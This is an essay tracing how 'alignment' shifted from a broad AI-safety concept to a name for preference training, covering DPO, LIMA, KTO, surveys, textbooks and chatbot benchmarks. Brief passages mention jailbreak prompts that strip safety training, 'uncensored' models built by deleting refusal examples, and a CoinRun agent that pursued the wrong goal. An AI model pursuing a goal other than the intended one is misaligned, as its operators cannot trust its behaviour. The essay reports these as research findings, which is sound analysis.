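Preferences, objectives and values can differ. For example, someone may prefer a flattering answer without valuing flattery. But whichever noun these abstracts use, they usually go on to describe a difficulty with training. Wang and colleagues discuss the disagreements between people that make reward models hard to train, and Kong and colleagues discuss instability and computing costs. *PILAF* is more careful than its opening suggests, because it treats preference data as a stand-in for values that nobody can observe directly. These four abstracts show that the formula had reached the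 main conferences, but not how common it was there.

The abstract of *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (ICML 2024) uses the word first for a goal and then for a method. It opens by describing a common approach to "aligning language models to human preferences", which is to learn a reward model and then use it to update the language model. A few sentences later, it calls this approach "the alignment procedure".

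### Cheap training on free data

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the Stanford paper that made this work affordable for universities, mostly calls it "preference learning". The paper tends to use "align" as a verb, for what a model does when training moves it towards people's choices, although its closing discussion does mention "capable, aligned language models".

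"Direct Preference Optimization" tested how well DPO learns from comparisons. In one experiment, a small model continued film reviews, and a program that detects positive sentiment supplied both the preferences and the final scores, so the experiment used no human preferences. DPO earned more reward than PPO for the same amount of drift from the starting model. For summaries and dialogue, GPT-4 compared the outputs with reference texts. It preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. Volunteers also judged some of the summaries, and GPT-4 agreed with them about as often as they agreed with one another.

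DPO was also much cheaper. OpenAI had needed contractors, a reward model and a reinforcement learning run to make InstructGPT. DPO needs only a starting model and a fixed file of comparisons, which someone else can have collected. Rafailov and colleagues used the Reddit comparisons that Stiennon's team had collected at OpenAI, along with 170,000 dialogues from Anthropic. Their largest models had about 6 billion parameters.

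In *Life after DPO*, a lecture to a Stanford course on 21 May 2024, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI wrote on a slide that it was now much "easier to get into alignment research", but that people outside industry still lacked the human data to do RLHF as companies do (Lambert, 2024). The slides also describe OpenAssistant, a collection of 161,443 messages in 35 languages by more than 13,500 volunteers. Its creators released it in April 2023 to "democratize research on large-scale alignment". *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) called OpenAssistant, Anthropic's dialogues and a Stanford collection the canonical feedback datasets in academic research.

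Because the data was free and the models were small, researchers could try a new loss function on the same comparisons as everyone else and report whether it did better. Many did, and *Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026) calls the results the "algorithm zoo" of 2023 and 2024, including SimPO, ORPO, IPO, ODPO, REBEL and APO. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024), a survey by researchers mostly at Peking University and Alibaba, notes that the "alignment process" often needs only a small amount of data.

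Low cost does not fully explain why DPO caught on. Lambert points out in the textbook that SLiC-HF, which also trains directly on comparisons, came out earlier but never caught on. He says it is hard to work out why researchers adopt one method over another. Cost also does not explain why researchers used the word "alignment", since "preference learning" was available. The most likely reason is that these groups were looking for cheaper ways to do what OpenAI had done with InstructGPT, which OpenAI's researchers had called aligning.

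### Which stage is the alignment stage?

In the same month as DPO, researchers at Meta and several universities published *LIMA*, short for "Less Is More for Alignment" (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 prompts with good answers, using no preference data or reinforcement learning. They took 750 of the examples from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and wrote most of the other 250 themselves. They called this set their "alignment training set".

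Zhou and colleagues wanted to test their superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, "while alignment teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. Alignment here means learning to answer like a helpful assistant. They also describe the answers in their training set as "stylistically aligned with each other", meaning that the answers share a tone.

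Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of other systems on 300 prompts. In 43% of cases, they judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's. The figure was 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. This is good evidence that a strong base model needs few examples to become a decent chatbot.

LIMA is much weaker evidence about alignment in the broad sense. If its hypothesis used the word that way, it would imply that what an AI system pursues is mostly a matter of format, which Zhou and colleagues did not argue. Only 13 of their training examples dealt with toxic or malicious requests. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 that had malicious intent.

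That October, a team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, released a 7-billion-parameter chat model. The goal in *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) was a small model "aligned to user intent". The team trained the base model Mistral 7B on conversations written by GPT-3.5. They then used UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts with four answers each, which GPT-4 had scored for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. For each prompt, they labeled the top-scoring answer as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected, then ran DPO on these pairs. Training typically took two to four hours on 16 graphics processors and required no human annotation.

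Tunstall and colleagues use the phrase "intent alignment" differently from Christiano. They call earlier models "unaligned" because "they do not respond well to natural prompts". They say that intent alignment used to be hard to quantify, and that benchmarks such as MT-Bench now target it. But MT-Bench includes mathematics, coding and science questions, so a model that tries to solve a user's equation and gets it wrong loses points, even though it is still aligned by Christiano's definition. Zephyr was much weaker at mathematics and coding than the leading commercial models.

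GPT-4 supplied the preferences for the training data and then also graded the two chat benchmarks. The warning from Ziegler's team about using the same judges to train and grade a model applies equally to a machine judge.

The results tables in the Zephyr paper have a column headed "Align" that lists each model's training method, such as RLHF for GPT-4 and a form of DPO for Zephyr, with a dash where a company had not published the information. Someone can fill in such a column without observing how the models behave. The paper also explicitly leaves safety aside, including whether the model gives harmful answers, even though the team's name, H4, stands for "Helpful, Honest, Harmless, Huggy".

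*KTO*, from February 2024, has the subtitle "Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization". Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed, describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point and mind losses more. Ethayarajh and colleagues used it to design a loss that needs no comparisons, only a label for each answer as desirable or undesirable. Training tries to raise the average of this value:

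$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the change in the answer's log-probability since the start of this stage, and $z_0$, the reference point, is an estimate of the KL divergence from the starting model. $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ weight desirable and undesirable answers, while $\sigma$ and $\beta$ work as in DPO. If $\beta$ is 0.1, both weights are 1, the log-probability of a desirable answer has risen by 2, and $z_0$ is 1, then the value is σ(0.1), or 0.52. If training made every answer in the data more likely and so moved the model further from its starting point, $z_0$ would rise too and cancel the gain, so the model has to learn what makes an answer desirable.

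The loss function follows psychology more loosely than the subtitle suggests. Its two weights are equal by default, so it does not weigh losses more heavily than gains. Ethayarajh and colleagues call such functions "human-aware losses", but they say in a footnote that they do not claim a simple loss function is fully aware of human behaviour.

For these researchers, alignment usually begins after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They report that for models of up to 7 billion parameters "alignment provides virtually no gains over SFT alone". In the LIMA paper, supervised fine-tuning is the alignment, so that claim would make no sense there. A reader of both papers could conclude that alignment takes only 1,000 examples and achieves almost nothing in small models, although the two results concern different stages of training.

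Ethayarajh and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the models' answers with reference answers for helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness. They also tested the models' knowledge, programming and reasoning. Training Zephyr's supervised model with KTO instead of DPO raised its score on grade-school mathematics from 40% to 53.5%. They present this gain in capability as the result of a better alignment method.

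### "Direct alignment algorithms"

By mid-2024 DPO had enough relatives to need a family name. In June a group from Stanford, the University of Massachusetts and the University of Texas proposed "direct alignment algorithms". Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, showed that three methods fit one general loss:

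$$L_{\text{DAA}} = g\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} \right)$$

The bracket is the same as in DPO. It measures how much more the model has shifted towards the chosen answer than towards the rejected one. Only the convex function $g$ differs. If $h$ is the bracket, then $g(h)$ is $-\log\sigma(h)$ in DPO, $(h-1)^2$ in IPO, and the larger of 0 and $1-h$ in SLiC.

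In the DPO example from the first section, $h$ was 0.3. DPO then gives a loss of 0.55, IPO 0.49 and SLiC 0.7, and all three push the model to widen the gap. If $h$ reached 2, the DPO loss would fall to 0.13 and would still push the model to widen the gap, while the SLiC loss would be 0 and would push no further. The IPO loss would rise to 1, because it is lowest at a gap of exactly 1 and increases when the model overshoots.

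The word "alignment" in this name therefore refers to the form of an equation, not to the training's success, and the paper is mostly about how the training fails. Rafailov and colleagues trained models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts, using each loss with seven values of $\beta$, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. As they let the models drift further from the starting point, the summaries improved and then got worse. When the limits on drift were loose, the models did best after only a quarter of the training data. For DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of a model's implicit reward in ranking pairs of answers had little or no relation to the quality of its summaries. Stiennon's team had found much the same rise and fall in 2020 with a separate reward model.

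Other researchers were adopting similar names at about the same time. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) came out in May. *BPO* (2024) followed in June and groups the same three losses as "Direct Alignment from Preferences". In December, Richardson, Srikumar and Sabharwal (2024) used "direct preference alignment" in *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic*. Lambert's textbook has a chapter on "direct-alignment algorithms". All these names keep the word "alignment" for methods that differ from earlier ones only in how they learn from preferences.

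*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), a paper on people with differing preferences, formally defines "the alignment problem" as designing a model that chooses responses that score highly under a reward function. The paper notes that in practice someone has to infer the reward from human feedback. But its definition still centres on maximizing a given reward, the habit Russell had complained about.

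### Lambert's definitions

Lambert's 2024 lecture distinguished these terms in a slide headed "Some definitions for 'alignment' of models". The slide describes alignment as a general notion of training a model "to mirror user desires", with any loss function. It lists preference fine-tuning and instruction tuning separately, and describes RLHF as a "specific technical tool".

Under these definitions, preference fine-tuning is one of several means of alignment, so both LIMA and KTO can count as alignment. The definitions are still narrower than the older ones. They refer only to users, so they leave out value alignment. They also treat alignment as something developers do to a model, whereas Christiano treated it as a property a system could have however it came about.

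Some researchers also used the word for methods other than training. Askell's team at Anthropic had improved scores on their alignment evaluations with a prompt alone, and in 2024 Kong and colleagues still used "test-time alignment" to describe prompting and steering a model's choice of words as it writes. Their own method alters the model's internal activity while it runs.

Lambert's lecture soon departed from the broad definition. The slide about getting into "alignment research" is about the preference fine-tuning that DPO had made possible. On a later slide, Lambert calls for "better evaluation for alignment" and gives RewardBench, a test of reward models, as the example.

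### "Post-training" as a rival name

Meanwhile, developers were adding training stages that had little to do with human preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, a program checks the model's answer to a mathematics problem or runs tests on its code, and the result is the reward. Lambert's team at the Allen Institute named the method in its 2024 paper on Tülu 3, and the Chinese company DeepSeek made it popular in 2025 with its R1 model. "Aligning with human preferences" is an awkward description of RLVR, because whether a mathematical answer is correct doesn't depend on what people prefer.

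In a March talk, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, Lambert (2026) describes how the vocabulary changed. Developers of open models spent 2023 on supervised fine-tuning and reproducing RLHF. In 2024 DPO dominated and the number of training stages grew. RLVR and more complex recipes followed in 2025, and training for agents in 2026. Lambert says attention shifted to "post-training" during 2024, and by then people saw RLHF as "one tool (that you may not even need)". On this account, the new name began to spread before RLVR became popular, because training already had too many stages for "RLHF" to cover. Lambert has worked on many of these models, so this is a participant's view.

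The talk also compares LIMA's 2023 statement of the superficial alignment hypothesis with a version from 2026. In LIMA, "alignment" teaches a model which format to use, while in the 2026 version, "post-training" merely surfaces what the model already knows.

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) explain in a footnote that they describe models as "adapted" to a task rather than "aligned" to avoid confusion with the AI safety literature. They keep "alignment" in the hypothesis's name for historical reasons.

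Their definition has no need of the word. They measure how complex a task $T$ is, for someone who already has a model with parameters $\theta$, by the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

$P_\theta$ is a program $P$ that can use the model, and $\delta$ is the required score, such as 90% on grade-school mathematics. The program may contain a prompt, some training examples or a few changes to the parameters, all of which add to its length. The hypothesis is then that a pretrained model lets a short program do many tasks that would otherwise need a very long one.

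Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program exactly, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short programs that worked. They tested mathematics, translation and following instructions, and found that 151 kilobytes, about the size of one image, could be enough for strong performance on some of these tasks. Pretrained models needed programs of megabytes or gigabytes to reach their best scores, and post-training made these programs much shorter. A hypothesis about "alignment" had become one about how easily a model can be adapted to do almost anything it has the knowledge for.

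Geng and Lambert's slides from July 2026 use the terms "preference tuning" and "post-training". They write that preference tuning is "a single, standalone unit of study" in research, but one part of a larger pipeline in practice. University researchers writing about a single loss function can call their subject "alignment" without much trouble, but a company with a dozen training stages needs a word for all of them.

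Their own experiments also use the word "preference" loosely. They trained a model with DPO on pairs in which the chosen answer came from a 3-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a 1-billion-parameter model. The trained model's score on grade-school mathematics rose from 76.0% to 81.5%, whereas training it to imitate the 3-billion-parameter model's answers lowered the score to 70.3%. In a recipe for general training, they again chose answers by the size of the model that wrote them, without a judge to decide which answer was better.

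"Post-training" has not replaced "alignment" as a name for this step. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) uses "aligning" for reinforcement learning in which a stronger Claude model gives feedback to a weaker one. One of the weaker model's tasks is to plan experiments in alignment research, so the paper uses the word for both the training and the research field. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (August 2026) still uses "alignment" for training on human feedback, and a psychology paper, *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (November 2026), introduces DPO as a form of "Direct Alignment from Preferences".

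The word has also spread beyond chatbots. *SAIL* (2026) uses it for training image generators on people's preferences about qualities such as composition, realism and aesthetic appeal. *MR-Align* (2025) uses "factuality alignment" to mean training a model to get facts right.

Some researchers use both names. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (June 2026) compared six "post-training alignment algorithms", including PPO, DPO and KTO. They started from publicly available models that had already learned to follow instructions, labelled these "base", and called the versions they trained further "aligned". Most of the aligned versions scored about the same as the originals on MT-Bench, but one, a Llama model trained with ORPO, fell from 6.33 to 2.12 out of 10. It still counts as aligned in the paper, since the label refers to the training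 a model had.

### "Safety alignment"

Recent papers call training a model to refuse harmful requests "safety alignment". A separate term is needed because a model like Zephyr can be called aligned even when its developers have set safety aside.

The open models of 2023 showed the need for a separate name. Lambert's 2024 slides describe a backlash against the chat version of Meta's Llama 2 and include the question of whether chat models should be "safe" at all. Some developers were already making "uncensored" models before Llama 2 came out, and one of the first dates from April 2023. They deleted training examples containing phrases such as "Sorry" or "as a language model" so the model would not learn to refuse. Such a model may meet Lambert's definition of alignment by doing exactly what its user asks, yet have no safety alignment. More refusal is not always better, and the slides distinguish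 reward models that handle safety well from those that favour refusing everything.

Writers often shorten "safety alignment" to "alignment". *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) says that jailbreaking prompts, which are worded to get a model to do what it would normally refuse, can easily remove alignment. A jailbroken model has the same parameters and still answers like an assistant, but it no longer refuses, so "alignment" here must mean safety alignment.

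The next paragraph of the same paper says that a few samples are enough to align a large language model, and cites LIMA. Here "align" means teaching the model to answer like an assistant. The LIMA model gave unsafe responses to 4 of the 10 malicious prompts in the paper's own test, but a reader who took the two passages together might infer that a thousand examples can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests reliably.

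## How surveys, textbooks and conference calls define alignment

A student who finds "align" used in two senses in neighbouring paragraphs may well turn to a survey or textbook for help. These works are often meant for beginners, so their definitions are good evidence of what newcomers learn to call alignment. They are weaker evidence of how newcomers later use the word, since someone can learn a broad definition and then spend years working on a single loss function.

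### Three surveys from 2023

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), from Huawei's research laboratory, describes its subject as getting language models to meet "human expectations". It gives no formal definition, but it lists misunderstanding instructions, producing biased text and making up facts as ways that models fall short.

The survey by Wang and colleagues came out in July 2023, and its main parts cover collecting data, training models and evaluating them. The part on training has about two pages on preference fine-tuning, while the survey has about four on sources of instructions and good answers to them, such as older language-processing benchmarks, hired writers and other language models. It also covers fine-tuning methods that save compute by changing only a few parameters. The part on measuring "alignment quality" starts with tests of general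 knowledge, reasoning and programming.

Under this definition, a model can become better aligned by learning arithmetic from worked examples, even if nobody has compared two of its answers. This definition is wider than the narrow sense of alignment but still far from the broad one. It is close to what developers now call post-training.

Two months later, *Large Language Model Alignment* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2023) criticized reviews of the subject for mostly covering "outer alignment", which means choosing a training objective that matches human values. It set out to add "inner alignment", which means making sure that a system trained on that objective actually pursues it. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a system failing to do so. An agent that had learned to play the video game CoinRun often ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level after testers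 moved the coin. The agent could have learned the wrong goal even if the reward was correct.

Shen and colleagues define alignment as ensuring that "both the outer and inner objectives of AI agents align with human values". RLHF is one way to work on the outer objective. It and its supervised alternatives take up about 5 of the survey's 46 pages. Scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise systems on tasks that people cannot judge unaided, gets nearly as much space. The survey also has chapters on inner alignment and on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. In the introduction, they warn that an AI with goals of its own could leave humanity powerless.

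Shen and colleagues rejected Christiano's definition, that an aligned system is trying to do what its operator wants, as too general. They wrote that almost all AI models are already trying to do what their creators want. If that were true, inner alignment would hardly be a problem, yet they devoted a chapter to how it fails. A few pages later they explained inner alignment as guaranteeing that a model is "intrinsically trying to do what its designer wants it to do", which is almost exactly the definition they had rejected.

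Their introduction also gives a simpler account, in which alignment means making a system's outputs agree with human values. Checking what a model writes would be enough under this account, but not under the formal definition. The CoinRun agent shows why this easily missed difference matters, because it behaved well while the coin was at the end of the level even though it had the wrong goal.

Ji and colleagues published the broadest of the three surveys in October 2023 and described it as "beginner-friendly". They define alignment as making AI systems "behave in line with human intentions and values", and add that it concerns a system's objectives more than its capabilities. Their four aims for alignment are robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. They divide the work into "forward alignment", or training systems to be aligned, and "backward alignment", or checking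 whether systems are aligned and governing them accordingly.

The survey by Ji and colleagues devotes about 9 of its 57 pages to kinds of feedback, preference models and RLHF. The rest includes scalable oversight, the cooperative game that Russell's group used to define value alignment, and training models to handle situations unlike those in their earlier training. About 13 pages cover testing and interpretability, and 5 cover governance. Ji and colleagues discuss the possibility of people permanently losing control of their future to misaligned systems. They note that alignment is only part of AI safety, because misuse and negligence also cause harm.

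Ji and colleagues extend "alignment" to governance, including treaties and regulators. This is broader than Christiano's usage, because a law that requires companies to test their models does not change what any model is trying to do. MIRI's wider usage, as Bensinger describes it, is a better precedent. Other writers were narrowing the word to a kind of training at the time.

All three surveys came out within four months, so the differences between them cannot reflect a gradual change in the word's meaning. They probably have more to do with which researchers each team had in mind. Shen and colleagues end their list of future directions with a call to bridge the language model and AI alignment communities, which they still saw as separate in 2023.

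### Surveys and dissertations since 2025

Lu, Fang and colleagues (2025), a large team mostly at the University of Georgia, tried to cover both traditions in *Alignment and Safety in Large Language Models*. They write of aligning models with human values, intentions and preferences, and they rank safety above honesty and honesty above helpfulness. In their view, an AI that honestly and helpfully explains how to make a bioweapon is misaligned with human values. It would still be intent-aligned if its operator wanted the instructions.

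Lu and colleagues trace the field to Bostrom's work on superintelligence and to MIRI, and describe its progress from "speculative concerns to deployed systems". The body of the survey is mostly about deployed systems. Five of its 13 sections cover supervised fine-tuning, RLHF, how the two fit together, later methods such as DPO, and ways of fine-tuning with fewer resources. The introduction mentions scalable oversight and interpretability as emerging directions.

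A newcomer could easily conclude from this history that companies turned a worry about superintelligence into a procedure that works. Lu and colleagues do warn that current methods may not scale to systems with superhuman abilities. But they also say the InstructGPT experiment, in which labelers preferred a small model to a much larger one, validated the idea that alignment techniques can matter more than scale in making AI "useful and safe". The labelers' choices are some evidence of usefulness, but the results on safety were mixed.

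Song's April 2026 survey treats "alignment tuning" as a phase of post-training and is almost entirely about preference data. It covers three stages: generating several answers to a prompt, judging them, and turning the judgments into something a model can train on. Song places supervised fine-tuning before alignment tuning, whereas Wang and colleagues had counted it as a main method of alignment.

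Some old concerns reappear in Song's survey in a different form. Researchers interested in scalable oversight worry that people will be unable to judge the work of very capable systems. Song reports that human judges already disagree too often on complex reasoning and programming, and that the field has moved towards using language models as judges. Ziegler's team had mentioned debate in 2019 as an aid to human judges. But in the debates Song describes, several AI judges criticize one another's verdicts until they produce more stable training data, without needing a person to follow the debate.

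Other recent works connect the broad and narrow senses in a single sentence. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning, calls RLHF the canonical way of aligning language models "with human values", then turns to the choice between RLHF and methods that need less compute, such as DPO. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), a doctoral dissertation, is more explicit about the change. It describes an important line of work that "reframes alignment as preference optimization", which implies that alignment could mean something else.

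Dissertations are useful evidence because the people who write them were recently new to the field. In *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models*, Jiang (2025) writes of aligning models with "human expectations" and divides the subject into data collection, training and evaluation. The survey by Wang and colleagues uses the same phrase and the same division, and Jiang names two of its authors as collaborators in the acknowledgements, so the definition very likely passed from one researcher to another.

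Only one of Jiang's five research chapters is about preference fine-tuning, and it presents an improved version of DPO. Two others are about generating training examples automatically, and one tests whether models obey detailed constraints. The fifth, "Aligning Large Language Models with Knowledge Editing", trains models to use corrected facts when they answer questions. People understandably expect a model's facts to be up to date, but "alignment" used this way covers nearly any improvement a user would welcome.

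The table compares the five surveys with the clearest outlines. The page counts are approximate, and the counts for Shen and colleagues and for Ji and colleagues include some material on other kinds of feedback or training.

| Survey | What alignment means | Space for preference fine-tuning | Scalable oversight, interpretability and long-term risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | Meeting human expectations | About 2 pages, against 4 on instruction data | Not among the three main parts |
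| Shen and colleagues, 2023 | Outer and inner objectives that match human values | At most 5 of 46 pages | All three |
| Ji and colleagues, 2023 | Behaviour in line with human intentions and values | At most 9 of 57 pages | All three |
| Lu and colleagues, 2025 | Agreement with human values, intentions and preferences | One of 13 sections, and parts of others | Oversight and interpretability as emerging directions, long-term risk as background |
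| Song, 2026 | A training phase that maximizes a reward for human preferences | Nearly all of it | Not main topics, though AI judges are |

The later surveys in the table are narrower than the two broad ones of 2023, but five surveys are too few to establish a trend, and their purposes differ. Song set out to write about data for one kind of training and had little reason to cover governance. For a newcomer, it matters more that Song, Wang and colleagues, and Ji and colleagues all call their subject "alignment".

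### Textbooks

Xiao and Zhu (2026) open the alignment chapter of *Foundations of Large Language Models* with the word's older meaning in translation, then say that with the rise of large language models people have come to use it for "aligning model outputs with human expectations". Their short history leaves out Russell, MIRI and the worry about machines with the wrong goals.

An example from the same chapter fits both meanings of "alignment". To show how to build fine-tuning data, Xiao and Zhu put an instruction to translate before the English sentence "How's the weather today?" and its Chinese translation. The pair helps to align a model in the new sense, but a researcher working on alignment in the old sense would have drawn links between the words of the two sentences.

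The chapter has separate parts on "instruction alignment", which is supervised fine-tuning, and "human preference alignment", which is RLHF, DPO and related methods. Human preference alignment takes up about 29 of the chapter's 48 pages, and instruction alignment about 16. Xiao and Zhu also count prompting as a kind of alignment that needs no training, much as Askell's team at Anthropic did in 2021. They divide the development of a language model into two stages, pre-training and alignment.

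By that division, everything after pre-training should count as alignment, but the book does not fully follow it. Xiao and Zhu put about ten pages on training models to reason in the last chapter, not in the alignment chapter. The broad sense of alignment appears mainly in about three pages on "weak-to-strong generalization", in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. Researchers study this partly as a stand-in for people supervising machines more capable than themselves.

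Another textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, counts reasoning as part of alignment. It was written for a graduate course on language models that can act in the world. Its section "Preference Tuning", less than two pages long, distinguishes preference alignment, value alignment and safety alignment, then adds "objective alignment" for subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer.

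Preference alignment concerns matters of taste that differ from person to person, such as writing style. Safety alignment sets hard limits, for example by training a model to refuse malicious requests. These definitions are useful up to a point, because a student who learns them will not assume that a pleasant model is also safe.

"Value alignment" is less clear. In their textbook, van Duijn and colleagues first define it as making a model's principles agree with broad human ethics, such as fairness and honesty. They then say that in practice developers write down a set of principles, so that the model "adheres to the policies set out by the developer". A company's policies may be ethical, but they may also protect its profits or reputation. By defining value alignment this way, van Duijn and colleagues assume that the developer's policies agree with human ethics, which is the question value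 alignment is about.

The textbook by van Duijn and colleagues calls RLVR "objective alignment". RLVR is hard to describe in terms of human preferences, but they add another kind of alignment rather than drop the word. The new term is easy to misread because they use "objective" as an adjective, as in "objective truth", while Shen and colleagues use it as a noun for the goals a system pursues. A model that got every sum right could have perfect objective alignment in the textbook's sense, but this would not show what goals it pursues.

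The narrowest use is in *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a specialist monograph on the theory of deep learning. Its chapter "Alignment, RLHF, DPO, and Preference Optimization Theory" covers preference data and reward models, then RLHF and DPO, and then the wider family of preference methods and their failures. One passage of the preface lists "alignment" among the book's subjects, while other lists of the same subjects use "preference optimization" instead.

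Zhao covers robustness, interpretability and how models behave on unfamiliar data separately from alignment, in other chapters, whereas Ji and colleagues treat all three as parts of it. A student who learned the word from Zhao might know as much about these subjects as one who learned it from Ji and colleagues, but would not think of them as alignment and might miss them when searching for work on it. Van Duijn and colleagues also have a whole chapter on interpretability, far from their page on value and safety alignment.

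### The AAAI call for papers

In July 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) invited papers for a special track on AI alignment at its next annual conference, AAAI-26. The linguist Mark Liberman reproduced the call in Language Log's *Alignment*, along with counts of how often the word appears in research. The organizers write that as AI systems become more capable, it becomes crucial that their "goals and actions" agree with human values. Wang's survey had referred only to what people expect from a model's answers.

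The call lists eight topics:

- value alignment and reward modeling
- scalable oversight and control
- robustness and security
- interpretability
- governance
- superintelligence
- evaluation
- participation

The organizers list superintelligence as a topic and ask how people can control and monitor systems that may surpass human intelligence in some respects. They also list participation, asking how the people AI affects can help choose the values it should follow.

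Preference fine-tuning fits best under the first topic, although papers about it could also fit under evaluation or participation. The topic's heading refers to values, but the question beneath it is how to model a diverse set of human preferences and align systems "to these same preferences". Although the call also covers superintelligence, the organizers describe value alignment in the terms of RLHF. People's preferences are a reasonable starting point for learning what they value, but the two can differ, as the case of flattery shows.

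Some of the blog's readers objected to the whole idea. One commenter thought the trouble lay with the people who deploy the systems, and that it was a pretence to say the systems needed aligning. The organizers had partly allowed for this view by including policies and regulations for how people develop and deploy AI in their definition of alignment. The survey by Ji and colleagues, which covers most of the same topics, extends the word in the same way.

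That overlap is evidence against dividing the senses by type of document. A writer's subject seems to be a better predictor. People writing about how to train a chatbot tend to call the training alignment, while people writing about the risks of AI tend to use the word for the larger problem. Song and the AAAI organizers fit a division in which surveys of methods use the narrow sense and official calls use the broad one. Shen and colleagues do not fit it, because they reviewed methods for language models and still included inner alignment and the loss of human control. Wang and colleagues and Xiao and Zhu do not fit it either, because they use alignment to cover most of post-training.

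The official half of the comparison also relies on a single call for papers, for a special track at AAAI. The track's organizers wanted submissions, so they had good reason to describe their theme broadly. Other large conferences, such as ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, write their own subject lists and may treat alignment as a much smaller topic.

A call for papers also shows only what its organizers hoped to receive. If most submissions had been new versions of DPO, all filed under the first topic, the track would in practice have been about preference fine-tuning, but the call would read the same. Finding out what researchers do under the name of alignment requires reading their papers and recording what each one aligns a model to, as several teams of reviewers have since done.

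## How benchmarks turned agreement with human preferences into a score

In 2023 and 2024, researchers built benchmarks that reduced the question of which chatbot is better aligned to a number. Developers could use these scores to compare two versions of a chatbot, which they could not do with a survey's definition of alignment. Some of the scores come from people's votes and most come from another language model that judges in place of people, but none of them measures the system's goals.

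### MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, concluded that existing tests missed a model's "alignment with human preference in open-ended tasks". They had fine-tuned Meta's base model LLaMA-13B on conversations to make a chatbot, Vicuna-13B. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the two models scored fairly close together, with 47.0 for LLaMA and 52.1 for Vicuna, but people often disliked the base model's answers to open questions. Like Bai's team at Anthropic, Zheng and colleagues called chat models "aligned" and the base models they were built from "unaligned".

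MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories, including writing, coding and mathematics. Every question has a follow-up. For example, a model is told to write a travel post about Hawaii, then to rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. In the cheaper of two versions, GPT-4 marks each of the 160 replies out of 10, and the average is the model's score. LLaMA-13B got 2.61, Vicuna-13B got 6.39, and GPT-4 got 8.99 when grading its own replies.

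Chatbot Arena relies on people instead. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes it, a visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". Only then does the site reveal the names. It turns the votes into ratings with the Elo system from chess or with the Bradley-Terry formula, which developers also use to train reward models. Here the formula gives one score to a whole model, not to each answer. On the usual Elo scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

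$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are their ratings. A model with a lead of 100 points should win 64% of the votes that are not ties. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, presented the site as a response to the difficulty of "evaluating the alignment with human preferences".

The site had about 30,000 votes after its first month in 2023, and by August 2026 its text ranking alone used more than 7.9 million votes for 394 models, according to Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی*. It is now a business that sells evaluations to AI developers, who use them to fit their models to users' preferences. LMArena (2026), the company that runs the site, announced $150 million in new funding in January.

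ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reproduces the text ranking for 9 to 15 November, in which Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1526 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 24th with 1485. By the formula above, voters would prefer Gemini to Kimi only about 56% of the time. ITHome notes that the ranking reflects users' subjective preferences and is not a test of absolute ability.

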